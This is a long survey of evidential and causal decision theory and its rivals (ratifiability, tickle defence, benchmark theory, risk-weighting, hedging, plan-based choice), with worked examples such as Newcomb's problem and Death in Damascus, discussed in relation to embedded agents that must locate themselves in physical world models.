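Half of all people have the parasite. Infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives P(infected | pets) = 0.8 and P(infected | doesn't pet) = 0.2. For the EDT agent, petting is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so she leaves the kitten alone. The CDT agent uses 0.5 as the probability of infection whether or not she pets the kitten. Petting is then worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 and not petting is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5, so she pets it.

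The CDT agent seems to be right. Not petting the kitten can't cure anyone, and it would deprive her of a small pleasure. Defenders of EDT reply that in any realistic version she would already have noticed whether she wanted to pet the kitten, and that once she has taken this into account, she learns nothing more from the petting itself (the "tickle defence"). If so, P(infected | pets) equals P(infected | doesn't pet), and the two theories agree. The numbers above are for an agent who has no such knowledge of herself.

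### The case for each theory

One attraction of EDT is that it doesn't need a concept of causation. It uses probabilistic dependence, which has a precise definition, while philosophers have long argued about what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to drop the word "cause" from philosophy. The best-known argument for EDT, though, is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem nearly always leave with a million dollars, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. This suggests that taking one box is the better choice if the aim is to get money.

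CDT's defenders answer that the two groups had different opportunities. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box if the agent appears to have blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes only the opaque box and makes $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both boxes and makes $1,000. Blue is much richer, even though Blue gives up $1,000 every month and Green could not have done better. Wells suggests that Newcomb's predictor likewise rewards people for a feature their brains had before they chose.

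Bluecomb shows that wealth alone doesn't prove good judgement, but it may not settle Newcomb's problem. The agent in Bluecomb knows the colour of her eyes, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, and even an EDT agent would take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the predictor found, and her choice is excellent evidence of it. Anyone who thinks such evidence should guide choice can accept what Wells says about Bluecomb and still take one box in Newcomb's problem.

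The strongest consideration for CDT may be what an informed friend would recommend. Suppose the agent's friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would pay more. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will signal "both", since this gets the agent an extra $1,000. The agent knows this without looking at the signal, so she seems to know already what she would do if she were fully informed. The rescuer in the mine, by contrast, didn't know which shaft an informed person would block.

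An EDT agent can reply that the friend's advice is right for someone who knows what is in the box. If she knew, she would take both boxes, because her choice would no longer be evidence about the money. But she doesn't know, so for her, following the advice is evidence that the box is empty. The reply is consistent, but it commits her to avoiding information that other people would want.

Defenders of CDT can also concede part of the argument from riches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take only one box, because this will lead the predictor to fill that box. On this view, it is still irrational to take only one box when the time comes.

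In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, Nozick said that the people he had asked "seem to divide almost evenly" and that each half thought the other silly. Surveys of philosophers have found a similar split. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 philosophers, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. For the 2020 survey, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give 39.0% for two boxes and 31.2% for one.

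Both figures rose mostly because the 2020 percentages cover only the 1,071 people who answered the question, leaving out another 714 who skipped it or didn't know the problem well enough, while the 2009 percentages include such people. Among those who picked a side, about 60% chose two boxes in 2009 and about 56% in 2020. The later survey also drew on a much wider range of departments, so this small shift may not mean that anyone changed their mind. The public may favour one box. When *Scientific American* invited readers to send in their answers in the 1970s, 483 of the 652 who replied said they would take one box.

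### Choices over time

An agent that lives for more than one step acts, receives a percept and acts again. Let h be the history of her acts and percepts so far, and let her care about the total utility up to some fixed final step. Everitt and colleagues define the value of doing a next, and then following the policy π, as

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | …) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where the sum runs over the possible next percepts, and V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with π once e has arrived. The theories differ in how they fill in the dots.

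| Version | Probability of the next percept |
|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e \| h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e \| h, a, and the rest of π) |
| Causal | P(e \| h, do(a)) |

In all three versions the agent works backwards from the last step, so she never plans an act she will reject when the time comes.

EDT has two versions because an agent's plan can be evidence, as well as her next action. The action-evidential agent conditions on what she is about to do. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on everything she would do later, including in situations that may never arise. Everitt and colleagues prove that extending CDT in the same way, by intervening on all future acts at once, changes none of the agent's predictions about the next percept. Future acts set by intervention are not evidence about the hidden state, and they can't affect a percept that arrives before them.

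A longer version of the kitten problem separates the two kinds of EDT agent. The agent again has a 0.5 chance of being infected. She can pay a doctor 4 to remove the parasite. If she doesn't, her chance of meeting a kitten is 1 if she is healthy and 0.2 if she is infected.

The CDT agent keeps her estimate of the risk at 0.5. If she skips the doctor and pets any kitten she meets, she expects −5 from the risk and 0.6 from the petting, or −4.4 in all, so she pays the doctor. Both EDT agents would refuse to pet a kitten, but they count that refusal as evidence at different times. The action-evidential agent counts it only once a kitten is in front of her. This makes her overall risk without the doctor 3/7, which is worth about −4.3, so she also pays. The policy-evidential agent counts from the outset that she *would* refuse. Her risk is therefore 11/31, worth about −3.5, and she doesn't see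 the doctor. She avoids the fee because of how she would treat a kitten she hasn't met, which seems even harder to defend than refusing to pet the first kitten.

Both kinds of EDT agent would rather not look inside the opaque box before choosing, because an EDT agent who has seen the contents takes both boxes, whatever she saw. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, both agents put the value of not looking at $990,000. The action-evidential agent puts the value of looking at $501,000. The policy-evidential agent puts it at only $11,000, because she counts her plan to take both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box shut. This does not contradict Good's proof that free evidence is always worth having, because the proof assumes that the agent's acts are not evidence about the states.

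CDT agents can also end up paying a lot of money. Suppose that before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The CDT agent knows that she would take both without the contract. With it, she will take one, and the predictor will foresee this. Signing is therefore worth $700,000 to her and refusing is worth $501,000, so she signs. The EDT agent would take one box anyway, so she keeps her $300,000.

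Wells has a more carefully controlled case in which the EDT agent does worse. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying gets her nothing extra. A perfect predictor has forecast her choice and set a light accordingly.

| | Forecast: takes it free | Forecast: pays |
|---|---|---|
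| Cheque | Light on | On or off at random |
| Invoice | On or off at random | Light off |

She can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If she looks, the light is on and she pays for the box, the predictor must have forecast that she would pay, and then the light can be on only if the box holds the cheque. She is therefore certain to gain $3,000 by paying. If she takes the box for free, there is a 1/3 chance that it holds the invoice, and she expects to gain about $2,667, so an EDT agent pays. If the light is off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by paying and is certain to lose $4,000 by taking the box for free, so she pays again. Whatever the light shows, an EDT agent who looks spends $3,000 on a box she could have taken for free, and she loses $2,000 on average. She can foresee this, so she pays the $2,000 fee not to look, takes the box for free and loses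 $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, ignores the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

The reply about unequal opportunities doesn't apply here, because a coin decides what is in the box. EDT's defenders could still argue that the loss comes from choosing afresh after updating. Before she sees the light, an EDT agent most prefers to look and then take the box for free, a plan she values at $1,000. She can't follow it because she updates on the light and then chooses again. The policy-evidential version doesn't help, since it also requires each later act to look best at the time. The case therefore counts against evidential choice after updating, but leaves open whether someone who could commit to a whole policy in advance would do worse than the CDT agent.

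### Why every act needs a positive probability

The EDT formula is undefined for any act that the agent is sure she won't perform, because P(e | a) is the probability of e and a together divided by the probability of a, which is zero for such an act. Everitt and colleagues therefore require every act to have a positive probability in every hidden state and after every history that could occur.

The model therefore can't represent a perfect predictor whose forecast is part of the hidden state. If a full box guaranteed that the agent would take one box, taking both would have zero probability in that state, which the model doesn't allow. The agent's model of herself is also always slightly wrong, because her actual policy is deterministic but her model gives some probability to acts she will never perform. Everitt and colleagues accept this because they want to study mistakes in planning, not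 in modelling.

Some philosophers doubt that a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to her own acts. Isaac Levi holds that while she is still deciding, she has no degrees of belief about what she will do. If Levi is right, an EDT agent has no P(s | a) to use. Joyce disagrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and thinks people may sensibly assign such probabilities. He adds that CDT could do without them. A CDT agent needs P(e | s, a), but a causal graph can specify this directly, even for an act she is certain to avoid.

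### Where the agent has to find herself

The one-shot formulas don't mention anything the agent has already observed, but their probabilities depend on it. The 0.5 for a full box belongs to someone who already knows that she is facing two boxes and a predictor. Let o stand for everything she has observed, which earlier formulas called x, and let whole worlds w take the place of hidden states and percepts. The two rules become

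EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(w | a, o) × U(w)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(w | o, do(a)) × U(w)

For the EDT agent, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | a, o) = P(w) × P(a, o | w) / Σ P(w′) × P(a, o | w′)

where the sum runs over all world models w′. The prior P(w) might come from the simplicity of the physics, and U(w) from what she values. P(a, o | w) is the probability that, in world w, she observes o and does a. If w is a complete description containing at most one candidate for being her, this is 1 when the candidate observes o and does a, and 0 otherwise. To fill in that number, she has to know which physical things in w are the agent, her observation and her act. Leaving o out of the formula wouldn't free her from this, since she would still have to find the act.

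A CDT agent reaches P(w | o, do(a)) in two stages. First she updates on what she has observed, and this stage has nothing causal about it. Everitt and colleagues prove that in their sequential model the CDT agent weights each hidden state by its probability given the history so far, which is an ordinary posterior. For whole worlds, that posterior is

P(w | o) = P(w) × P(o | w) / Σ P(w′) × P(o | w′)

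and P(o | w) again depends on whether w contains the agent observing o. She then intervenes on her act, so she must also know which physical event in w to change.

In Oesterheld's five-world example, an EDT agent who supposes she takes an action becomes certain of world 4 or certain of world 5, depending on the action. A CDT agent instead keeps her posterior of 1/2 for each and asks what would have happened in world 5 if the agent there had acted as it does in world 4.

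This question is awkward if world 5 is a deterministic cellular automaton, in which the rules and the starting pattern fix every later cell. The agent could act differently only if a rule failed or the starting pattern had been different. Arif Ahmed has argued that CDT gives bad advice in some deterministic cases of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal theorists have amended the theory in response, while Joyce and others have defended it as it stands. Either way, the CDT agent must decide which cells are the agent and which of their changes are the act before she can ask her question.

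Philosophers seldom notice this requirement because their models usually meet it in advance. In Everitt and colleagues' graph, some variables are labelled as acts and others as percepts, so whoever draws the graph has already decided what counts as the agent acting or observing. Everitt and colleagues concede that neither theory, as they state it, is fully physical, because the agent's model of the environment doesn't contain the agent herself. Philosophers often use centred worlds for the same purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a centred world specifies which individual is the agent, and when and where she faces her decision. A world model in purely physical terms doesn't include this information.

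An agent can therefore follow either theory without solving naturalized induction if she remains Cartesian in the sense that someone else supplies the labels. If she has only physical world models to work from, EDT and CDT both require her to locate herself in them before she can compare options, so Oesterheld's claim is correct for both theories.

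## Other theories from academic philosophy

Most other decision theories in academic philosophy change one part of EDT or CDT to fix a case in which it seems to give bad advice. Some test whether a choice still looks good once the agent has made it. Others change how she compares options, what she counts as a cause or how she scores a gamble, and a few have her choose a plan instead of an act. Philosophers proposed these changes without discussing agents that must locate themselves in a physical world model, so we have to infer from each rule whether it removes that task.

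### Choices that undermine themselves

CDT's best-known difficulty after Newcomb's problem comes from Gibbard and Harper. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) analyses a version in which Tereza runs into Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. Death goes to the city written in his appointment book, which he filled in earlier using a very reliable prediction of where she would be. She dies if she is in that city and survives if she is not. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing subtracts 1.

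| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flees to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death's predictions are right 99% of the time. For an EDT agent, staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing is worth −0.9, so she stays and saves the fare. For a CDT agent, the values depend on her probability q that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9 − 10q, so she should flee if q is below 0.45. But as she becomes more confident that she will flee, q rises, and soon staying looks better. If she then leans towards staying, q falls and fleeing looks better again.

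Gibbard and Harper were not troubled by this instability. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) quotes them as writing that "the strangeness lies in the cases". The man in their version still goes to one city or the other, but Reed Richter's variant is harder to dismiss. A thirsty traveller stands halfway between the two cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. He chooses one step at a time. Each step towards a city makes him think that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. He paces about for four hours before walking to the nearer city, even though he can foresee that CDT will have him do this.

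In 2007 Andy Egan published the Psychopath Button case, in which CDT seems to recommend something foolish. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them, but he would much rather live alongside them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Wedgwood's *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem* assigns pressing a value of −90 if Paul is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and not pressing a value of 0. With these values, CDT recommends pressing if Paul currently thinks the probability that he is a psychopath is below 0.1. EDT recommends not pressing, because pressing would be overwhelming evidence that he is about to kill himself.

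Most people seem to side with EDT in these cases. Daniel Dohrn reports in *Egan and Agents* that philosophers without training in decision theory strongly agreed with Egan when asked informally. Not all specialists agree. Schwarz, for example, thinks CDT gets these cases right.

Richard Jeffrey had already proposed a test for choices that undermine themselves. An option A is ratifiable if, on the assumption that the agent has chosen A, no other option has a higher expected utility. That is, for every alternative B,

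Σ P(s | A chosen) × U(A, s) ≥ Σ P(s | A chosen) × U(B, s), summing over states s

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, an agent who assumes she has chosen one box values one box at $990,000 and both at $991,000. If she assumes she has chosen both, the values are $10,000 and $11,000. Taking both boxes is therefore the only ratifiable choice, so an evidential theory that requires ratifiability agrees with CDT.

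The test gives no guidance to Tereza or Paul, because neither has a ratifiable option. Wedgwood thinks this is the wrong result for Paul, who can leave the button alone and so isn't in a paradoxical situation where every choice is irrational.

### The tickle defence

The tickle defence, discussed earlier with the kitten problem, holds that an agent who has noticed her own desires learns nothing more from her act, so EDT never gave the bad advice. Ellery Eells argued that any sophisticated agent can learn enough about herself for the defence to work, even when no particular feeling reveals the answer. His "metatickle" is a proposition T that describes all of her relevant beliefs and desires.

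The argument begins with a common cause, such as the parasite, that influences both the act and the state the agent cares about. If she is rational, the cause can influence her act only by giving her certain beliefs and desires. Once she knows what those are, the act carries no more information about the cause, so

P(s | A, T) = P(s | T)

An EDT agent who knows T therefore gives each state the same probability whichever act she considers. She pets the kitten and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

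David Lewis accepted that this works for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind, but pointed out that people often can't tell how strong their desires are, and that a decision theory should apply to them too. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that every normative theory idealises. CDT, for example, requires an agent to weigh up all the relevant causal relationships, which may be just as hard.

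Brian Skyrms raised a more damaging problem by asking how the agent comes to know T. She presumably learns it by deliberating, so Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which her probability of taking both boxes moves towards whichever act currently looks better. Let d be the difference between P(full | one box) and P(full | both boxes). By EDT's formula, taking one box is worth $1,000,000d − $1,000 more than taking both, so it looks better whenever d is above 0.001.

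Eells and Jeffrey thought the act would stop being evidence by the end of deliberation, when the agent is nearly sure what she will do. Skyrms modelled this by letting d shrink to zero as she approaches certainty about either act. An undecided agent begins with a large d and leans towards taking one box. As she grows surer that she will, d falls, and when it reaches 0.001 the two acts look equally good and she stops deliberating. She is then almost certain to take one box. She ends up certain of taking both only if she was nearly certain of it at the start.

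Huttegger thinks that Skyrms's agent stops deliberating too soon. When the two options tie, her acts are still evidence about the box, so she could learn more by continuing to deliberate. In Huttegger's model, d shrinks for as long as she deliberates, however sure she is of her choice. She may lean towards taking one box for a while, but once d drops below 0.001 she reverses and becomes certain that she will take both.

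Huttegger's result requires that the agent act with "integrity", meaning that her choice comes entirely from her beliefs, her utilities and a decision rule she endorses. If she thinks the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by reflection, d may never fall far enough, and she may take one box. This is a serious limit because a predictor that has scanned her brain probably does know such things, and a brain scan is one of the most natural explanations for its success.

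Khan shows that the reconciliation also fails in Damascus. Let x be the probability that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and y the probability that he is there if she flees. By EDT's formula, staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9 − 10y, so she prefers to stay whenever x + y is above 0.9. Deliberation moves x and y towards each other. If they move at the same speed, their sum stays constant, so their starting values determine her choice. If Death is 99% reliable, the sum is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, and Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. A CDT agent doesn't become certain of this, and the two theories agree only if the different parts of the deliberation happen to proceed at particular speeds.

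### Deliberation in CDT

CDT agents can deliberate in the same way. James Joyce argues that an agent should act only on the basis of all the information she can get, including what her own inclinations tell her about the world. If Tereza thinks she will flee with probability p, she should assign a probability of 0.01 + 0.98p to Death being in Aleppo. She keeps adjusting p until the two acts have the same expected utility, which happens when p is about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, but that does not fit the payoffs in the table.) If pressers are always psychopaths and non-pressers never are, Paul settles on a probability of 0.1 for pressing.

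At these points the agent is indifferent, and it isn't obvious what she should do next. Frank Arntzenius holds that deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision, which gives each act some probability. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that this proposal miscalculates expected utilities in many of Egan's cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Joyce holds that every act is permissible at the point of indifference, though an agent with a suitable random device could also use it to choose. So Paul may press the button, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks pressing is plainly irrational.

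Meacham points out that random devices change the problem. If Tereza can toss a coin whose result Death can't predict, she has a 50% chance of survival, compared with almost no chance in the original case.

None of this helps an agent who has to find herself in a physical world model. The probabilities in these theories still depend on everything she has observed, so she still needs a posterior over worlds. The tickle defence even adds to the work. To use T, she needs

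P(w | a, T, o) ∝ P(w) × P(a, T, o | w)

where the last factor now also depends on whether she has, in world w, the beliefs and desires that T describes. She therefore needs a bridge hypothesis for her beliefs and desires as well as for her observations. Deliberational theories require much the same, because they treat her changing inclinations as evidence about the world.

### Benchmark theory

Wedgwood keeps the conditional probabilities of EDT but multiplies them by how good an option is compared with the others in the same state, instead of by how good its outcome is overall. The paper's title comes from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which Frodo wishes that he lived in better times and Gandalf answers that we can decide only what to do with the time we are given. For Wedgwood, the "time" is the state of nature, the part of the world that the agent can't affect. Since she can't choose her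 state, her decision should depend only on how her options compare within each state, not on how good one state is compared with another.

The theory measures each option against a benchmark b(s), which in the simplest version is the average utility of all the options in state s:

Value of A = Σ P(s | A) × [U(A, s) − b(s)]

In the Psychopath Button case, the benchmark is −45 if Paul is a psychopath and 5 if he isn't. Suppose pressing the button would make him certain he is a psychopath, and not pressing it would make him certain he isn't.

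| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath | Value of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses | −90 + 45 = −45 | 10 − 5 = 5 | −45 |
| Doesn't press | 0 + 45 = 45 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |

Under benchmark theory, Paul should not press the button in Egan's case. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is $500 above the benchmark in each state and taking one is $500 below it, so the agent should take both. The theory's verdicts therefore match CDT's in Newcomb's problem and EDT's in Egan's case, which many philosophers find attractive.

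Benchmark Theory runs into trouble when a third option is added. Schwarz's *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* gives Paul an extra act worth −210 if he is a psychopath and −10 if he isn't. This act is worse than the other two in either state, but it lowers the benchmarks to −100 and 0. Pressing now scores 10 and not pressing scores 0, so the theory implies that Paul should press.

Wedgwood anticipated this problem, because people nearly always have countless terrible options. He leaves the insane ones out of the benchmark, including any option that does worse than some other option in every state. Schwarz replies with a case in which the theory recommends such an option. An agent can press a red button, a green button or neither, and is confident that her twin in another room will do the same. Pressing neither always pays $60. Pressing green pays $55, $0 or $40, depending on whether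 the twin presses red, green or neither. With suitable payoffs for red, green gets the highest score, although the agent knows it will pay less than pressing neither. It seems odd to exclude an option as insane before applying a theory that would otherwise recommend it.

Another of Schwarz's examples uses only the original two options. If the benefit of pressing when Paul is not a psychopath rises from 10 to 100, pressing scores −45 and not pressing scores −50, so he should press. Yet if he presses, he will be certain that he is a psychopath and won't get the benefit. This seems to me the most serious objection, because no rule about which options to exclude can resolve it.

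Briggs (2010), in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, offers an explanation of why every theory in this debate has counterexamples. Briggs treats a decision rule as a voting rule in which the voters are the agent's possible future selves, one for each option she might choose. Each self votes with the beliefs she would have after choosing that option. In Newcomb's problem, both selves would rather have taken both boxes, so the vote is unanimous. In the Psychopath Button case, each of Paul's possible selves votes for the option he didn't choose. Briggs sets out two conditions that a good rule should meet and proves that no rule can meet both, much as Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system has every feature we would like.

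Dohrn stays closer to EDT, departing from it only when the agent can tell in advance that her acts would be misleading evidence about something they don't affect. The agent then replaces her conditional probabilities with fictional ones that are the same for every act.

Apart from Dohrn's fictional values, these proposals use the same probabilities as EDT. Subtracting a benchmark changes the number that P(s | A) multiplies, and counting votes changes how the results are combined, but the agent still has to work out the probability of each state given her act and her observations.

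### Changing the causal model

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), Wolfgang Spohn accepts CDT but argues that its defenders have drawn the wrong causal graph and should take one box in Newcomb's problem. Spohn's "reflexive" model adds a node for the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead her to act. That situation causes the act, and it can also cause the forecast, because the predictor makes the forecast by anticipating it. An agent who considers which decision situation to be in can therefore treat the million as an effect of that situation. A two-boxer will answer that the forecast is already in place when she starts deliberating, so she cannot influence it.

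Spohn has a related idea for games. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, and each player's act is best given what the others do. In Spohn's dependency equilibrium, the players' acts may be correlated. Every act a that a player might perform must have the highest conditional expected utility,

Σ p(b | a) × u(a, b), summing over the other player's acts b

where p is a joint probability distribution over both players' acts. (For acts with zero probability, Spohn uses the limit of distributions in which every act has some probability.) In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, suppose each partner's silence makes the other's silence almost certain, and each one's confession makes the other's confession almost certain. Silence then costs about one year in prison and confessing costs about five. Both staying silent is a dependency equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

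Huw Price has a subjectivist view of causation. On his view, to call A a cause of B is, roughly, to say that an agent who wanted B could sensibly do A to get it. This reverses the usual explanation, which is that it makes sense to do A for the sake of B because A causes B.

*“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu 2018) develops this view through an example from Michael Dummett. For months, whenever a man says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it turns out not to contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying "Click!". If saying it costs twopence, the case becomes a Newcomb problem, because the contents of the envelope are already settled and staying silent saves the money.

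Price and Liu use the case to set a dilemma for CDT. If its defenders rely on a test for causation that is independent of rational choice, such as the rule that causes never come after their effects, they must explain why rational choice should always respect that test. If they instead define causes as whatever it is rational to use as means, they can't use CDT to find out whether saying "Click!" is rational, because they need the answer before they know what causes what. Price and Liu think this second option leads to agreement with EDT. Causalists can still say that the envelope would have been free of bills anyway, and that the man wasted his twopence. Dummett replied that our ordinary ways of judging such claims break down in cases this strange.

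These proposals change which correlations an agent may act on, but not how she learns about the world. On Price's view, she needs the same evidential probabilities as an EDT agent. Spohn's extra node represents the agent's own state of mind, so an agent with only physical world models must also find that state in them.

### Risk and hedging

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility changes how an agent scores a gamble. List the possible outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The score is

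u(x₁) + Σ r(P(xᵢ or better)) × [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summing from i = 2 to n

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability p of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious agent, r(p) is lower than p, so she gives less weight to improvements she might not get.

This explains the choices in Allais's example. Suppose utility equals dollars and r(p) = p^1.25. In the first case, the certain $2,400 scores 2,400, while the gamble scores 0.99^1.25 × 2,400 + 0.33^1.25 × 100, or about 2,395. In the second case, $2,400 on 34 tickets scores about 623 and $2,500 on 33 tickets scores about 625. The agent therefore takes the certain money in the first case and the larger prize in the second, as many people do.

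Scoring interacts with the other parts of a decision theory. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* treats it as one of three axes, alongside the supposition rule and the relation between earlier and later choices, and notes that theorems rule out some combinations. For example, a risk-weighted agent can have reason to avoid free evidence even when her acts tell her nothing about the states. But she still needs probabilities of worlds before she can apply r, because each P(xᵢ or better) is a sum of them.

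Robert Nozick and William MacAskill suggested hedging between EDT and CDT. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick gives each act a weighted sum of its evidential and causal expected utilities:

Value of A = w × EU_EDT(A) + (1 − w) × EU_CDT(A)

Nozick scores an act by adding its expected utility under EDT, weighted by w, to its expected utility under CDT, weighted by 1 − w. He also adds a third term for what the act symbolises, which is left out here. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, EDT favours taking one box by $979,000 and CDT favours taking both by $1,000, so an agent should take one box if w is above about 0.001. If the transparent box held $900,000 instead of $1,000, w would have to be above about 0.92. This fits Nozick's observation that people who are sure of their answer to the standard problem often waver when the amounts change.

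Nozick's weights express how much each kind of reason counts, whereas MacAskill's are the agent's degrees of confidence that EDT or CDT is correct. MacAskill's theory explains Egan's case neatly. If Paul thinks there is a 5% chance that he is a psychopath, the expected utility of pressing is 5 higher than that of not pressing under CDT, but 90 lower under EDT. He should therefore hold back if he has even 6% confidence in EDT. The calculation assumes that a unit of utility means the same in both theories, which is easier to accept here than for theories that disagree about what is valuable. Hedging doesn't reduce an embedded agent's dependence on naturalized induction, since she has to work out both expected utilities.

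### Choosing plans

Another group of theories changes the standpoint from which the agent chooses. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, observes that standard decision theory makes agents give special weight to the time of decision, which can lead to problems that they foresee.

Meacham discusses an example by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, speeding up so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. The whole apple is worth 1 to Eve, and each piece is worth its fraction of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any particular one makes her slightly better off. Under both EDT and CDT, she therefore takes every piece and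 ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't blame EDT or CDT for Eve's misfortune. Both theories would let her bind herself to stop after some number of pieces if she could, and the three philosophers think her misfortune only shows how useful this ability is. Meacham finds this defence unconvincing because it amounts to saying that Eve would be fine in some other situation, when some rules would keep her in Eden in this one.

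David Gauthier's and Edward McClennen's theories are rules of this kind. McClennen defends resolute choice, in which the agent sticks to her original plan. Gauthier adds the condition that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. Suppose a farmer can get help with her harvest only by sincerely promising to help her neighbour next week. The help is worth 5 to her, and helping in return will leave her 2 worse off. Under standard theory, she should break her promise when next week comes, because by then keeping it can only make her worse off. Under Gauthier's theory, she should keep it, because she still gains 3 overall compared with never having promised.

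Both theories apply only if the agent has made a plan. By the time she makes one, she has normally learned a great deal, including that she is a farmer with a harvest to bring in. She chooses the plan using her posterior at that point, so resolute choice frees her only from reconsidering the plan in light of later observations.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory goes back further. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem that the agent might face. The theory ranks strategies by

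CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w), summing over worlds w

where ic and iu are her initial credences and utilities, and the colon stands for either evidential or causal supposition. She then performs whichever act the best strategy assigns to her present problem. She need not have made any plan beforehand. Since the choice of her very first credences would be arbitrary, Meacham prefers to read ic as her "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have with no evidence at all.

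The evidential version avoids the losses that EDT agents incur by choosing after they update. In another of Arntzenius's examples, the Yankees play ten games against the Red Sox and have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If she will win, she gets $1 more by betting on the Red Sox, and if she will lose, she loses $1 less. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7. An evidential agent who ranks strategies in advance also bets on the Yankees every time. For the same reason, she would look at the light in Wells's case and then take the box for free.

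Cohesive decision theory has odd results of its own. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, its evidential version recommends taking only one, whatever the agent sees inside. It also recommends that an alcoholic go to the bar for the company, even if she expects to give in and drink, because it ranks strategies by how good it would be to follow them, regardless of the chance that she won't.

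The important change for an embedded agent is that the ranking uses ic, which doesn't depend on what she has observed. In Oesterheld's five-world example, two strategies might differ only in what she does on observing x. If worlds without an agent observing x are compatible with either strategy, the first strategy leaves worlds 1 to 4, and the second leaves worlds 1, 2, 3 and 5. Under each strategy, each remaining world has a probability of 1/4. Worlds 1 to 3 add equally to both totals, so the comparison depends only on worlds 4 and 5. Although she doesn't have to rule out worlds that lack her observation, she still has to recognise which process in world 4 or world 5 is following the strategy.

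The agent also needs a posterior when she acts. Meacham defines a decision problem as her *current* credences, her utilities and the available acts, so she has to update before she can look up what the best strategy prescribes. Meacham presents this as an advantage, because the theory doesn't ignore what she has learned. A second version, for agents unsure what their initial credences were, uses current credences to average over the possibilities, so the ranking itself depends on a posterior.

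Meacham doesn't discuss agents who are unsure which physical process they are. The theory could treat Eve and the baseball bets the same way if strategies assigned acts directly to observations, as policies do in updateless decision theory, instead of to credences. The agent would then not need a posterior to determine which act her strategy assigns, but she would still need to know what following the strategy amounts to in each world.

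## How the choice changes with what counts as the agent

Deciding which physical processes are instances of the agent matters because reasonable answers can lead to different acts. Oesterheld devised two small problems in which the choice can depend on whether another agent counts as an instance of the person choosing.

### Two button problems

In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same utility function are in the same world, each in a room with a button. Their shared utility goes up by 1 if agent 1 presses her button and down by 50 if agent 2 presses hers. The chooser knows that agent 1 is an instance of her but is unsure whether agent 2 is too, and assigns that probability q.

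If agent 2 counts, the chooser could be either of them, and it seems natural to give each possibility half of her credence. She then has a probability of q/2 of being agent 2 and 1 − q/2 of being agent 1. A CDT agent holds the other agent's act fixed, so for her, pressing is better than not pressing by

(1 − q/2) × 1 + (q/2) × (−50) = 1 − 51q/2

This is positive only if q is below 2/51, or about 3.9%.

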